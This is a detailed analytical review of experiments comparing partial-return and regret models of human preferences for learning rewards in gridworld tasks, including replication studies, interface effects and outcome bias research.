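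In the delivery task, the start value represents the best the van could have done, and it has the weakest of the three fitted weights. These results therefore support the part of regret that looks ahead much better than the part that looks back at missed alternatives. Later work sometimes reads more into the regret model than this evidence justifies. For example, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes human decision-making as inherently counterfactual, meaning that people compare what happened with what could have happened under other choices. That may be true, and the paper cites psychological research for it.

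*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human answers to avoid the cost of collecting them, and cites Knox and colleagues to justify labeling by regret instead of summed reward. The losses support that choice between the two models. But a simulated person who follows regret exactly gives the start its full weight, and Knox and colleagues expect people to deviate from any simple model, including theirs.

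## Which model recovers the reward people were taught

The losses in the previous section come from models that were given the correct rewards. An engineer has only people's choices and must infer the rewards from them. Knox and colleagues therefore tested reward recovery separately. In the delivery task, the model that predicted choices with the lowest loss was not the best at recovering the rewards.

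### From choices to a score

The learning algorithm has the map, the segments and people's answers, but not the payoffs that the subjects learned. It adjusts the rewards to minimize the loss, which in the delivery task means finding six numbers, presumably one for each payoff. The team then computed the best policy for the learned rewards with value iteration, a standard procedure that keeps updating each cell's value from its neighbors' values until they settle. If several moves tie for best, the policy picks one of them at random. Finally, the team calculated how much the policy earns under the taught rewards, averaged over all starting cells, and converted this average return to a score:

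score = (policy's return − random return) / (optimal return − random return)

Random return is what a van earns by choosing every move at random. A score of 0 is therefore no better than random driving, 1 is optimal, and Knox and colleagues call anything above 0.9 near-optimal. If random driving earned −60 on average and the best policy earned 40, for example, a policy that earned 30 would score 0.9. (The formula is the one in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. The original paper leaves the random return out of the denominator, which is probably a misprint, because an optimal policy would then not score 1.)

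Scoring the policy makes more sense than comparing the learned reward values with the taught ones, because different rewards can produce the same driving. But it can also hide mistakes, since an algorithm that wrongly learned coins are worthless could still get a high score on a map where coins rarely affect the best route.

### Estimating regret during learning

A regret-based algorithm needs new state values whenever it adjusts the rewards, and solving the whole map each time would be slow. Knox and colleagues avoided this with successor features, which are expected tallies of what a fixed policy encounters from a given state onward.

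Suppose a policy takes the van from some cell over five white cells, one of which has a roadblock, and then to the destination. Its tallies for the starting cell are 5 white, 1 roadblock and 1 destination. Under the taught rewards, these tallies are worth −5 − 1 + 50 = 44. If the algorithm's current estimates are −3 for white road, −2 for a roadblock and 20 for the destination, the same tallies are worth −15 − 2 + 20 = 3. The tallies don't change when the estimates do, so the algorithm only has to multiply and add to get the policy's new value.

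The team built a list of policies by drawing random rewards and finding the optimal policy on the map for each draw, until 300 draws in a row produced nothing new. They removed any policy that was optimal under the taught rewards, so that the list did not contain the answer, and 70 policies remained. The algorithm estimates a state's optimal value by averaging the listed policies' values there under the current guess of the rewards, with most of the weight on the best policy. It uses a weighted average because a smooth formula lets it calculate in which direction to adjust the rewards.

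This method is slower and less stable than adding up rewards. The loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so the team used the rewards from the point in training where it was lowest. The regret model also uses the map's layout while learning the rewards, whereas the partial-return model needs it only afterward, to compute a policy. Part of any advantage the regret model has could come from this extra information.

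### Results from the human choices

Knox and colleagues randomly split the 1,812 answers into equal parts, learned a reward function from each part under each preference model, and scored the resulting policies. Each part contains fewer answers when there are more parts, so varying the number of parts shows how much data each model needs.

| Number of parts | Answers in each part (approx.) | Which model was near-optimal | p-value for the difference in scores |
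|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,812 | Both | – |
| 2 | 906 | Both, every time | – |
| 5 | 362 | Both, every time | 0.043 |
| 10 | 181 | Both, every time | 0.028 |
| 20 | 91 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 50 | 36 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 100 | 18 | Regret more often | 0.076 |

The p-values come from Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. Each test takes the difference between the two models' scores on every part, ranks these differences by size, and checks whether the larger ones mostly favor the same model. The team replaced scores below −1 with −1 so that a few disastrous policies would not count for more than ordinary failures.

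With about 180 or more answers, the choice of model hardly mattered in practice because both models scored above 0.9. Regret scored higher in all five parts of the five-way split and in seven parts of the ten-way split. Regret also scored above 0.9 more often with 18 to 91 answers, which is the more useful result because human answers are expensive.

The evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest. With five parts, an exact two-sided test can't give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, even if the same model does better in all five. The reported 0.043 matches a large-sample approximation, which is unreliable for five pairs. A strict correction for running five tests would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01, and only the results for 20 and 50 parts would pass. All the parts also come from the same 50 people, who judged one map with one set of payoffs. The tests therefore show that the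 difference is fairly robust to how the team divided these answers, but they can't show that it would appear with other people or tasks.

Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other randomly generated maps with the same payoffs. This is a harder test, because rewards that happen to produce the right route on one map may fail on another. The models performed about equally well with 1, 2, 10 and 100 parts, and regret did better with 5, 20 and 50. With 5 and 20 parts, partial return fell short of near-optimal performance about twice as often as regret. But none of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2), and Knox and colleagues say they cannot conclude from this test that regret is better.

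On the original map, the regret model also matched or beat the expected-return and three-weight models at every training set size, whether the standard was near-optimal driving or only better-than-random driving. The three-weight model had the lowest loss on the same answers when given the taught rewards, but it did not recover the reward better than the regret model.

One reason may be that the best possible regret is always 0, wherever on the map a segment takes place. If people follow regret, the segments they rank highest are exactly the ones with optimal moves. Knox and colleagues used this property to prove that unlimited answers about every pair of segments would always determine the best policies, whether or not the answers are noisy. The property doesn't hold under the weights fitted to people, which are −0.53 on start value and 0.94 on end value. With these weights, a flawless segment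 near the destination scores higher than a flawless one far away, so the highest-ranked segments tend to be near the destination. The fitted weights may describe people better, but they make good decisions harder to identify from people's answers.

### Why partial return failed on the first-stage answers

Partial return and regret scored similarly on the full dataset only because of the pairs the team added in the second stage. On the 1,437 first-stage answers alone, partial return scored −12.7 and regret scored 0.999.

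To score as low as −12.7, a van has to keep accumulating penalties for driving on road, because hitting a sheep subtracts only 50 and ends the episode. The team discounted each step by a factor of 0.999 when scoring policies, because otherwise a van that never stopped would have a return of negative infinity. With this discount, driving on white road forever gives a return of about −1,000. If random driving earned −60 and optimal driving 40, as in the earlier example, such a van would score −9.4. The policy learned with partial return therefore probably kept the van driving endlessly.

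The cause is the weakness described earlier. When segments have equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change partial return's predictions. Suppose the algorithm learns rewards that are all 3 too high, so that white road gives +2 instead of −1, brick +1 instead of −2, the destination +53 instead of +50, and a sheep −47 instead of −50. The loss is the same as with the taught rewards, and more answers of the same kind would not help.

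Under the shifted rewards, however, the best policy is to avoid the destination. The van earns $2 for every move on plain white road and can keep collecting forever, while the destination pays $53 once and ends the trip. The algorithm has therefore learned the wrong policy, even though it has learned every difference between the payoffs correctly. A regret-based algorithm can rule out the shift because people prefer the direct route to the destination, which would be a mistake under the shifted rewards.

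Many earlier researchers worked around this ambiguity in different ways. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards and also made every attempt at a task last the same number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward at each step then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But forcing a task to continue after the agent has finished changes the task, and Knox and colleagues advise researchers who do this to explain how it biases the agent's behavior.

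### Repairing the problem with segments that end early

The second-stage pairs solve the problem by comparing segments with different numbers of moves before the end. In the earlier example, a van reaches the destination in three moves over white road, and a shortened segment shows only the last move. Under the taught rewards, partial return gives the short segment an 88 percent chance of being preferred. The algorithm treats the two missing moves as empty steps after the end of the task and fixes their reward at 0. If every other reward is 3 too high, the long segment has a return of 2 + 2 + 53 = 57 and the short one has 53. Partial return would then give the long segment a 98 percent chance, so people's answers can distinguish between the two sets of rewards.

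To check that these pairs made the difference, Knox and colleagues removed them from the full dataset. They kept the other second-stage pairs, in which one segment ends the task and the other does not. The scores were again −12.7 and 0.999. Partial return's results therefore depended far more on which comparisons were included than on having several hundred extra answers.

The repair assumes that people place no value on the time after the task. This may be wrong for a real delivery van, which could start on another job. The answers can't justify the assumption, because the algorithm must use it to interpret them.

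The repaired partial-return model's success is also a little surprising, since people did not choose by partial return. Knox and colleagues offer an explanation in their later work on mistaking advantage for reward. A partial-return algorithm fits one number per move so that the sums over segments explain people's choices. Negative regret is also a sum of one number per move, called the optimal advantage, which is 0 for an optimal move and below 0 for any other. If people choose by regret, an algorithm that assumes partial return will learn the advantage and treat it as reward. An agent that maximizes the total can then do no better than 0, and it gets 0 only by making optimal moves, so its policy is still right even though the algorithm assumed the wrong model of people's choices.

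*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* cites this result to explain why partial return can still lead to an optimal policy. The result holds exactly only if the algorithm learns the advantage without error. With small errors, the learned advantages around some loop in the map may add up to slightly more than zero, and the agent will then circle forever. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned advantages as rewards with agents that took the move with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of these, the better agent was the one they expected, based on whether the best loop's total was positive or negative and whether the agent ought to finish the task. Including steps after the end of the task moved the highest learned advantage in each state closer to zero, but the agents could still be biased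 toward finishing or avoiding the end.

This explanation fits the human results only loosely. The advantage of a move depends on where the van is, and six payoffs are too few to give every cell and direction its own number. People also gave the start of a segment only about half the weight that regret requires, which puts them between the harmless case and the harmful one that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy analyzed. In the harmful case, people ignore the start and the agent learns to treat means as ends.

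### Separating the people from the formula

Reward recovery depends on how well a model describes people and on how much an algorithm can learn from their answers using the model's formula. On the first-stage data, partial return's bad score is weak evidence about how people choose, because the pairs could not have revealed the constant even if everyone had chosen by partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later saw the same problem in subjects they had trained to judge by partial return. Partial return fitted these subjects' choices better than it fitted those of untrained subjects, but it often failed to recover a good reward until the team added 50 artificial comparisons with early endings.

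Simulated answers can separate the two influences. Knox and colleagues generated 100 delivery maps that varied in size, layout and payoffs. On each map, they used each preference model to label randomly generated pairs of three-move segments, then used the same model to learn from those labels. Each model therefore matched the process that produced its labels exactly, and any remaining difference came from the formula and the learning method. Some segments ended early, which provided the information about the constant that partial return needed.

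Regret still did better than partial return at every training set size, with or without label noise. In the reported map-by-map counts, regret was near-optimal on 83 of the 100 maps with 30 labels per map, compared with 73 for partial return. The counts were 97 and 86 with 300 labels, and 96 and 91 with 3,000. The difference in scores was significant at the 0.05 level in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Some of regret's success with human answers may therefore be unrelated to how people choose.

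Partial return can lose information even when no constant is involved. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −10 or in two steps with a reward of −4 each. The two-step route is better, with a total of −8. A person who compares single steps by their reward, and never makes a mistake, will prefer either −4 step to the −10 step. But they would give the same answers if the two steps had rewards of −6 each, which would make the two-step route worse, with a total of −12. Their answers therefore reveal the order of the rewards but not their sizes. A person who judges by regret would switch, because the first step of the longer route is optimal in the first case and a mistake in the second. Noise helps partial return here, because people make more mistakes when the rewards are close together, so the error rate carries information about their sizes.

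Longer segments also reduce the problem, because they show more of what a decision leads to. In simulations on 30 maps with noiseless labels, partial return did much better as segments got longer. By 20 moves it performed about as well as regret, and sometimes slightly better. The human comparisons used segments of three moves, where the choice of preference model matters more.

Knox and colleagues also trained each model on labels generated by the other. Both models did best on their own labels, and partial return did better on regret's labels than regret did on partial return's. These results imply that the partial-return algorithm learned better than the regret algorithm when the simulated person judged by partial return. Regret's advantage on the full human dataset is therefore some evidence that people were closer to regret, although it is less direct than the losses. The simulations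 also suggest that a regret-based algorithm's performance would drop more if people strayed far from its assumptions.

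## Whether the result survives new samples, questions and instructions

The human evidence for regret so far comes from 50 people who took the same lesson and judged the same map. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have since varied the lesson, the screen and the question in a series of randomized experiments, first posted in January 2025 and extended in April 2026. They tested whether an interface can get people to choose the way an algorithm assumes they do. Each experiment also has a control group that nobody steered toward any model, so the controls can show whether the original result holds in new samples.

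### The control groups

Four of these groups judged tasks without randomness, three using the delivery map and one using a new gridworld with a spaceship. The last two columns give each model's noiseless accuracy.

| Study | People in control group | Numbers on screen during practice | Question | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 50 | Score, two best possible scores, opportunity cost | "Which shows better behavior?" | 48.6% | 55.9% |
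| Training | 10 | Score so far | "Which path do you prefer?" | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Space | 10 | Score so far | "Which path do you prefer?" | 60.0% | 72.9% |
| Question | 9 | Score so far | "Which path do you prefer?" | 54.8% | 69.9% |

Regret predicted more choices than partial return in every group, by 7 to 15 percentage points. In the display study, partial return was slightly less accurate than a coin flip. The sampling helps explain this, because the team had oversampled pairs on which the models disagree, and people whose choices tend to follow regret will often go against partial return's prediction on those pairs.

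However, the display study's control group is almost certainly the 2022 sample. The January 2025 version gives the group's size as 50, the same as in 2022. The 2026 version divides it into 42 people who judged first-stage pairs and 8 who judged second-stage pairs. The second-stage group gave 375 answers, the same number that the totals in Knox and colleagues imply. The recruitment rules, the $5 payment and the survey's pass mark are also the same, and both papers report that, by mistake, subjects never saw the consent form.

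Some details don't match. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues count 1,418 first-stage pairs instead of 1,437. They also write that no two subjects saw the same pair and that the two segments always started in different cells, but the 2022 data contain repeated pairs and shared starts. These differences look more like mistakes in describing the 2022 dataset than evidence that the data are new. The 48.6 and 55.9 percent figures should therefore count as a rescoring of the 2022 answers, not a replication.

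That leaves 29 people as new evidence. They were recruited from Prolific, a different online marketplace. Most of the pairs they judged on the delivery map came from random moves, so regret's lead does not depend on hand-picking pairs where the models disagree. The control groups in the training and question studies received the same instructions and judged pairs from the same pool. Each model's accuracy differs by only about one point between the two groups, which is reassuring given how small they are. The result also held in the space group, which used another map with different payoffs.

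Ties may explain part of the gap. Any three moves on plain white road cost $3, so partial return predicts no preference for many random pairs. If the scoring counts a tie as wrong whenever the subject picks a side, partial return is marked wrong on these pairs even though it didn't predict the opposite choice. Partial return is still an incomplete account of people's choices, because they do have preferences between such segments. But a gap of 15 points doesn't necessarily mean that people often preferred the segment with less reward.

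### Did the lesson teach people to judge by regret?

Subjects in the display study had unusual help, because the screen showed them their regret while they practiced driving. Regret was the difference between the best possible score from the start and the best possible score given the moves so far. The screen showed all three numbers and labeled the difference "opportunity cost", which the instructions explained as the least amount of money lost by taking this route instead of the best one. Subjects then had to say which segment showed better behavior, which sounds like a request to grade the driver. A skeptic could reasonably say that the experimenters taught people to judge by regret and then found that people judged that way.

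The objection probably applies to the 2022 result too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that subjects in the display study were taught by the 2022 procedure, and the 2022 subjects apparently answered the same question. If the control group is the 2022 sample, then the 2022 subjects saw these screens.

The newer control groups are the best evidence that the practice display did not strongly influence the result. Their practice screens showed only the score so far, which is partial return, and the team chose the question "Which path do you prefer?" to avoid steering people. A strong influence from the display should have made these groups lean toward partial return, but regret still led by 13 to 15 points.

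The paper contradicts itself about what one of these groups saw. Its main text says that the training study's controls received the same teaching as the subjects in the display study, which would include the opportunity cost. An appendix says that the controls saw the score so far and learned no other statistic. The appendix is probably right, because it describes the screens one by one and because the training study used new names for all its statistics. If the main text is right, the reply is much weaker.

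In the question study, one group had to say which path "reflects better decision-making", which points toward regret at least as clearly as "better behavior" does. This group's choices fit regret no better than the choices of people asked simply which path they preferred. So the wording of the 2022 question probably did not produce the result by itself.

These control groups do not remove every influence of the lesson, because all the subjects still learned that the aim is to maximize profit and drove to the destination themselves before judging anyone else's driving. People who watched the same clips without that preparation might pay less attention to where the van could go next, but none of the groups tests this.

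### Four attempts to change how people choose

In each study, the team also tried to push some groups toward partial return or regret. The table compares the target model's accuracy in each of these groups with its accuracy in that study's control group.

| Study | Target model | People in influenced group | Accuracy of target model | Change from control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 64 | 75.3% | +26.7 |
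| Display | Regret | 65 | 75.8% | +19.9 |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | 75.5% | +21.8 |
| Training | Regret | 10 | 75.4% | +6.6 |
| Space | Partial return | 10 | 86.3% | +26.3 |
| Space | Regret | 10 | 72.6% | −0.3 |
| Question | Partial return | 9 | 65.2% | +10.4 |
| Question | Regret | 9 | 68.7% | −1.2 |

In the display study, one group saw each segment's score and the payments that made it up beside the clips. Another group saw the two best possible scores and the opportunity cost. Nobody told either group to use the numbers. Both groups' preferences shifted strongly toward the model whose statistic they saw, and both differences were significant on accuracy (p < 0.001) and cross-entropy loss (p < 0.01).

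The groups judged different mixtures of pairs, which probably exaggerates the display's apparent effect. Second-stage pairs, in which one segment ends early, made up about 21 percent of the control group's data, 46 percent of the partial-return group's and 41 percent of the regret group's. Many of these pairs may be easy to predict. As an extreme case, suppose both models were right on every second-stage pair. Partial return, which was right on 48.6 percent of the control group's pairs overall, would then be right on 35 percent of that group's first-stage pairs. Applying these two rates to the partial-return group's mixture gives 65 percent, about 10 points below the accuracy observed in that group. For regret, the same calculation leaves a gap of about 9 points. The display therefore probably did change people's choices, but perhaps by much less than the differences in the table.

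An engineer could not use this method in practice, because a program can display regret only if it already has the true reward function. The display study mainly shows that people will use such numbers if they have them, though about a quarter of the choices still did not match the number on the screen.

The training study hid the statistics while people made their choices and taught them to calculate one themselves. One group learned to calculate the "score so far". The other learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn.

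The two rules favor different vans in the earlier example, where one van drives three cells toward the destination and the other goes back and forth over a coin. If both start six cells away, the first van has scored −3 so far and can still earn 48, so it can finish with at most 45. The second has scored −1 and can still earn 44, so it can finish with at most 43.

Subjects calculated the statistics for several segments and got feedback. They chose between six pairs without guidance, learned the rule from a worked example, then practiced on twelve more pairs with corrections from the program. They were also warned against using the other rule. The partial-return group, for example, learned that a van's likely later score was not a reason to pick it. In the main task, each group was asked directly which path scored higher on that group's statistic.

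Both groups ended up following their rule about 75 percent of the time. The lesson in partial return had a much larger effect because people started further from that rule. The loss also improved significantly in both groups (p < 0.01).

Extra teaching about the task could have helped subjects understand the payoffs without changing how they judged segments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues answer that, in that case, both models should fit a trained group's preferences better. But the regret model fit the group taught about partial return worse than it fit the control group. This is a good answer, although some of the improvement in the regret group could still come from the extra practice.

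The accuracy tests are less reliable than the loss tests. The paper reports p = 0.0025 for the increase from 68.8 to 75.4 percent, but with 473 and 491 answers, a standard comparison of these percentages gives about 0.02. For the space study, it reports p = 0.049 for a 26-point difference, which fits a few dozen answers per group rather than several hundred. The large shifts toward partial return are still convincing, but the 6.6-point shift toward regret is less so, especially with ten people in each group.

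**Using the rule in a new game.** In practice, an engineer would have to teach people a rule in a task with a known reward and then ask them about a task whose reward is unknown. The space study tried this by teaching subjects a rule on the delivery maps and then the payoffs of a new game, in which the goal is to get a spaceship to Earth. The payoffs are +50 for arriving, −100 for a fatal collision, −5 for each move in open space, −15 for each move in an asteroid field, +3 for a gold nugget and −1 for a piece of space junk.

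The partial-return rule carried over very well, but the regret rule had no visible effect. The team suspects that calculating the best possible future score after learning two games tired people out. On seven-point scales, the regret group found it harder to focus than the partial-return group (2.4 against 1.2, where 1 means "very easy") and rated themselves less able to work out their statistic (4.6 against 6.0). Both differences were significant at the 0.05 level. But fatigue seems a weak explanation, since 2.4 is close to "very easy". Difficulty with the calculation is more plausible, because people can add up a score from what they see but have to plan a route to find the best possible one.

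There was also little room for improvement. The control group already matched regret on 72.9 percent of choices, and no group in any of these studies exceeded 76 percent for regret. A lesson that worked as well here as in the training study would have added only a few percentage points, which would be hard to detect with ten people per group.

Accuracy and loss disagree about which group's choices were fit better in the space study. After the lesson, partial return matched 86 percent of the trained group's choices, while regret matched 73 percent of the control group's. But by loss, regret fit the control group better than partial return fit the trained group. Ties may explain this. When two segments have equal scores and the subject answers "same", a noiseless model can count the answer as correct, but the loss on that answer is still 0.693. A group that had learned to compare scores would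 give many such answers.

The question study changed only the question participants answered. One group was asked which path "has better immediate outcomes", another which path "reflects better decision-making", and the control group which path it preferred. The researchers chose the two leading questions by voting among themselves. They had planned for ten people per group but settled for nine because they could not find a tenth suitable subject for one group in time.

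Asking about immediate outcomes raised partial return's accuracy from 54.8 to 65.2 percent (p = 0.016) and significantly improved its loss. This shift matters more than its size suggests because a few words produced it in people who had learned no rule. But partial return still described this group less well than regret described the controls. In the team's charts, progress appears to influence choices in all three groups, so people apparently still considered where the van ended up even when asked about immediate outcomes.

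The question about decision-making did not shift people's preferences toward the regret model. The difference was not significant for accuracy (p = 0.71) or loss (p = 0.69). People may already have understood "which do you prefer" as a question about good driving, in which case the new wording added nothing. But with only nine people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

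### Whether people agreed with the rules

After the main task in the training study, subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". The average was 4.2 for the partial-return rule and 6.3 for the regret rule. The difference is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with ten people per group. In the space study the averages were 4.8 and 6.6.

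These ratings are useful because they do not depend on a reward scale, a choice rule or a selection of pairs. People followed the partial-return rule on three quarters of the pairs even though they had considerable doubts about it, so their compliance is weak evidence of how they would choose without instructions.

The ratings have their own bias, though. The lesson describes the goal as maximizing profit, and a rule that favors the highest final score obviously serves that goal better than one that ignores everything after the clip. Subjects may have been rating how well each rule fit the task they had learned rather than how well it fit their own way of judging. With a different goal, such as earning as much as possible before the clip stops, the ratings might have reversed.

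### What the algorithm learned from the new answers

The team also tested how well rewards could be recovered from each group's answers. They randomly divided the answers into training sets ten times and counted how often the resulting policy was near-optimal.

In the display study, answers from the influenced groups led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's answers did, for both models and at nearly every training set size. In the training study, teaching people regret helped the regret algorithm, but teaching them partial return did not prevent the failures of the partial-return algorithm described earlier. With larger training sets, the partial-return algorithm did better on answers from people who had learned regret, as the first version of the paper notes.

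The pool included 72 pairs in which one segment ended early, but few of these may have shown an early arrival at the destination, because random driving is more likely to hit a sheep than to find the single destination. The team added 50 artificial comparisons that all showed an early arrival, and these helped the partial-return algorithm with every group's answers. However, the team labeled them with the partial-return model and the true rewards instead of having people judge them, so the experimenters supplied some of the missing information. Answers that fit a model better are therefore not always better training data for it.

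In the space and question studies, the regret algorithm also did better with answers from the groups that the team had pushed toward regret, although those answers fit the regret model no better than the controls' answers did. The team judged these comparisons by eye from charts, without significance tests. With nine or ten people per group, a few individuals could produce such a difference, so the result is weak evidence that the lesson or the question helped.

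### The start state remains untested

The new studies do not test how the regret model handles pairs of segments that start in different cells. In the training and question studies, both segments in every pair start in the same cell, and the space study followed the same protocol. On such pairs, the expected-return model makes the same predictions as the regret model, so the accuracies of 68.8, 69.9 and 72.9 percent apply to both.

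In the training study, the lesson on "regret" used the "biggest possible final score," which is the expected-return statistic. The team left out the start value because it made no difference to the answers. Subjects therefore never learned to compare a van's result with what it could have achieved from its starting point, and their high agreement ratings apply to the simpler rule.

The new samples therefore confirm that people consider where a segment leads. The evidence on whether they also allow for a bad starting position still comes from the 2022 answers, in which the start value had only about half the weight that the regret model requires.

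### What a fitted model describes

A small change in the question's wording raised partial return's accuracy by 10 points, and showing people numbers on the screen or giving them a short lesson appears to have raised it by more. These changes should not have mattered if people's choices reflected one fixed rule. A result such as "regret fits people better" therefore applies to the people tested, given the question they were asked and what the screen showed them.

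The interventions differed in what they changed. A subject asked which path has the highest score so far is doing arithmetic, and the answer need not express a preference. The training study shows that people can apply a rule, which is useful to an engineer but is weak evidence of how easily their preferences change. The question study is a better test of this because its subjects still had to make their own judgment, and the shifts in that study were small or absent.

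People also moved toward partial return more easily than toward regret. This may be because they already judge segments partly by where they lead. Another possible reason is that future value is hard to calculate. The display study gives some support to the second explanation, since regret's accuracy rose considerably when the screen did the calculation. The size of that effect is uncertain because the mixture of pairs was different.

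A preference model's assumptions include the wording of the question and the information on the screen. An engineer who uses the partial return model could ask people about immediate outcomes, but would also need comparisons that show whether finishing the task is worthwhile. An engineer who uses the regret model could probably just ask which trajectory people prefer, at least if the task is as simple as this one and the people have practiced it.

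## Judging decisions or outcomes when chance intervenes

Nothing in the delivery task or the space game was random, so regret and the change in expected return always predicted the same preferences. When chance is involved, a driver can choose the best route and still end up worse off than one who chose badly, and the two models predict different preferences between those drivers.

The regret of an action depends on Q(s, a), which averages over everything that could have followed it. The change in expected return depends on what actually followed. For a single step, the difference between them is luck:

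luck = [reward + V(next state)] − Q(s, a)

change in expected return = luck − regret

Luck averages zero over many tries of the same action, but it can be large on any one try.

### A gamble at even odds

Knox and colleagues describe a task with one choice. A safe action gives a reward of 0. A risky action gives +11 or −10 with equal probability, and the task then ends. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision and the starting state has a value of 0.5.

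| What the person sees | Regret | Luck | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Gamble that wins | 0 | +10.5 | +10.5 |
| Gamble that loses | 0 | −10.5 | −10.5 |

The regret model predicts a 62 percent chance that a person prefers the losing gamble to the safe action, because gambling was the right decision even though it lost 10. Under the change in expected return, the safe action leads by 10, so the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 99.995 percent. Between the winning and losing gambles, the regret model predicts an even split because the decision was the same, while the other model predicts an almost certain preference for the win.

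Choices based on outcomes can leave out information an agent needs. If the prize falls from 11 to 9, the gamble loses 0.5 on average and the safe action becomes the better decision. A person who judges by regret will now tend to prefer the safe action. A person who judges by outcomes and makes no mistakes will still rank the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. Knox and colleagues use this case to prove that even unlimited error-free answers based on outcomes can't reveal whether the agent should gamble. Occasional mistakes would help in principle, because people make more of them when the outcomes are closer in value. But the model predicts that someone will prefer the safe action to the win about once in 60,000 choices with a prize of 11 and once in 8,000 with a prize of 9, so an algorithm would need a huge number of answers to detect the difference.

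Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and the interface. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might benefit from both kinds of judgment. With a lottery, judgments of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### The tunnel experiment

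Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the two models on people by adding tunnels to the delivery map. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, at no cost. Entering a tunnel is a good choice far from the destination, because the van may come out much closer, but a mistake near it. On the map used for the comparisons, entering either of the two leftmost tunnels was the best move, and entering either of the two rightmost was a bad one.

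The team randomly assigned people to three groups of ten, which differed only in the question they answered. They chose the phrase "start with" to draw attention to both the reward collected and where the van ended up.

| Question | Accuracy of change in expected return | Accuracy of regret |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" (control) | 67.8% | 65.9% |
| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | 69.4% | – |
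| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | – | 61.2% |

The control group's results are too close to favor either model. Each group judged at most 500 pairs, so a gap of 1.9 points amounts to fewer than ten answers. The models also probably made the same prediction on most of those pairs, since they can differ only when at least one van enters a tunnel. The team reused the sampling method from its earlier question study, in which most segments were random moves. If the map's 100 cells include only the four tunnels described above, a van making three random moves will enter one in roughly a ninth of segments, and about a fifth of pairs will include a tunnel trip. If the models made opposite predictions on 100 pairs, the gap would mean that the change-in-expected-return model was right on about 55 and the regret model on about 45. A split at least that uneven happens by chance more than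 a third of the time.

Bad luck in the tunnels also seems to cost little. Suppose a van enters one of the left-hand tunnels and comes out of the other. It can move onto white road for $1 and drive back in for free, with a two in three chance of coming out on the right. If the two right-hand exits are equally good, the unlucky trip leaves the van only $1 below its average result, and a lucky trip leaves it $0.50 above. In the gamble, luck was worth $10.50, whether good or bad. Subjects who overlooked the second chance may have seen a bad exit as a serious setback, but neither formula would describe those subjects well, because both use the exact state values.

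The question about decision-making was meant to bring choices closer to the regret model, but that model's accuracy fell by 4.7 points. With just under 500 answers per group, a change of that size would occur by chance about one time in eight, even if every answer were independent. The model's loss improved slightly (p = 0.41). The "start with" question raised the accuracy of its target model by 1.6 points and barely changed the loss (p = 0.88). Neither question had a detectable effect on the fit of its target model.

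The "start with" question did have one significant, unintended effect. It made people's choices fit the regret model better than the control group's did. The paper reports p < 0.05 in its main text and p < 0.01 in an appendix. Perhaps people took the question to mean which route they would choose before knowing where the tunnel led, which would make it a question about decisions. But the effect could easily be a fluke, because this was one of four comparisons between a group's loss and the control group's, and the test treats each person's 50 answers as independent.

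The rewards learned from the answers are also inconclusive. When the algorithm assumed that preferences depend on the change in expected return, the "start with" answers produced near-optimal policies more often than the control answers. The decision-making answers helped the regret algorithm only with larger training sets. With smaller ones, they did the same as the control answers or worse.

### Outcome bias

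Psychologists studied a similar question long before anyone trained agents on comparisons. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked whether people rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well. They told subjects everything the decision-maker had known, including the odds, so the outcome gave no further information about the quality of the decision.

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Decisions that succeeded scored 0.70 points higher on average than identical ones that failed. Subjects rated the success higher in 44 percent of matched pairs, the failure higher in 9 percent, and the two equally in 46 percent.

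Their third experiment is the closest to the tunnels, because it used money and known odds. Forty subjects rated choices such as taking an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200, on a scale from −30 to 30. They rated that choice 7.5 on average when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Across the four gambles, winning raised the rating by 9.9 points. Subjects also rated the decision to turn down a gamble 5 points higher if they learned that the gamble would have lost. None of the preference models compared on the delivery task can explain this second effect, because it depends on an event outside the segment.

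Because these subjects rated both versions of each decision, they may have inferred from the contrast that the result mattered. Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment avoided this by showing each of 111 students only one version. The students read about a classmate who twice picked a deck of cards to draw from. Each draw won $20 for both of them or nothing. The students then said how much they would pay, or need to receive, to let the classmate choose again. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate choose and 1 became less willing. After two draws that won nothing, 5 became more willing and 20 less.

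Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated part of the first experiment in a preregistered study of 692 online workers. Each person read one version of a story about a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The outcome's effect on ratings was 1.10 standard deviations when a physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. The same stories produced effects of 0.53 and 0.21 in the original experiment, but the designs differ too much for a direct comparison. Other recent estimates are also large. *Differences in decisions affected by cognitive biases* (2023) reports 0.73 standard deviations among 409 people, and *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* (2019) reports 1.69 among only 46.

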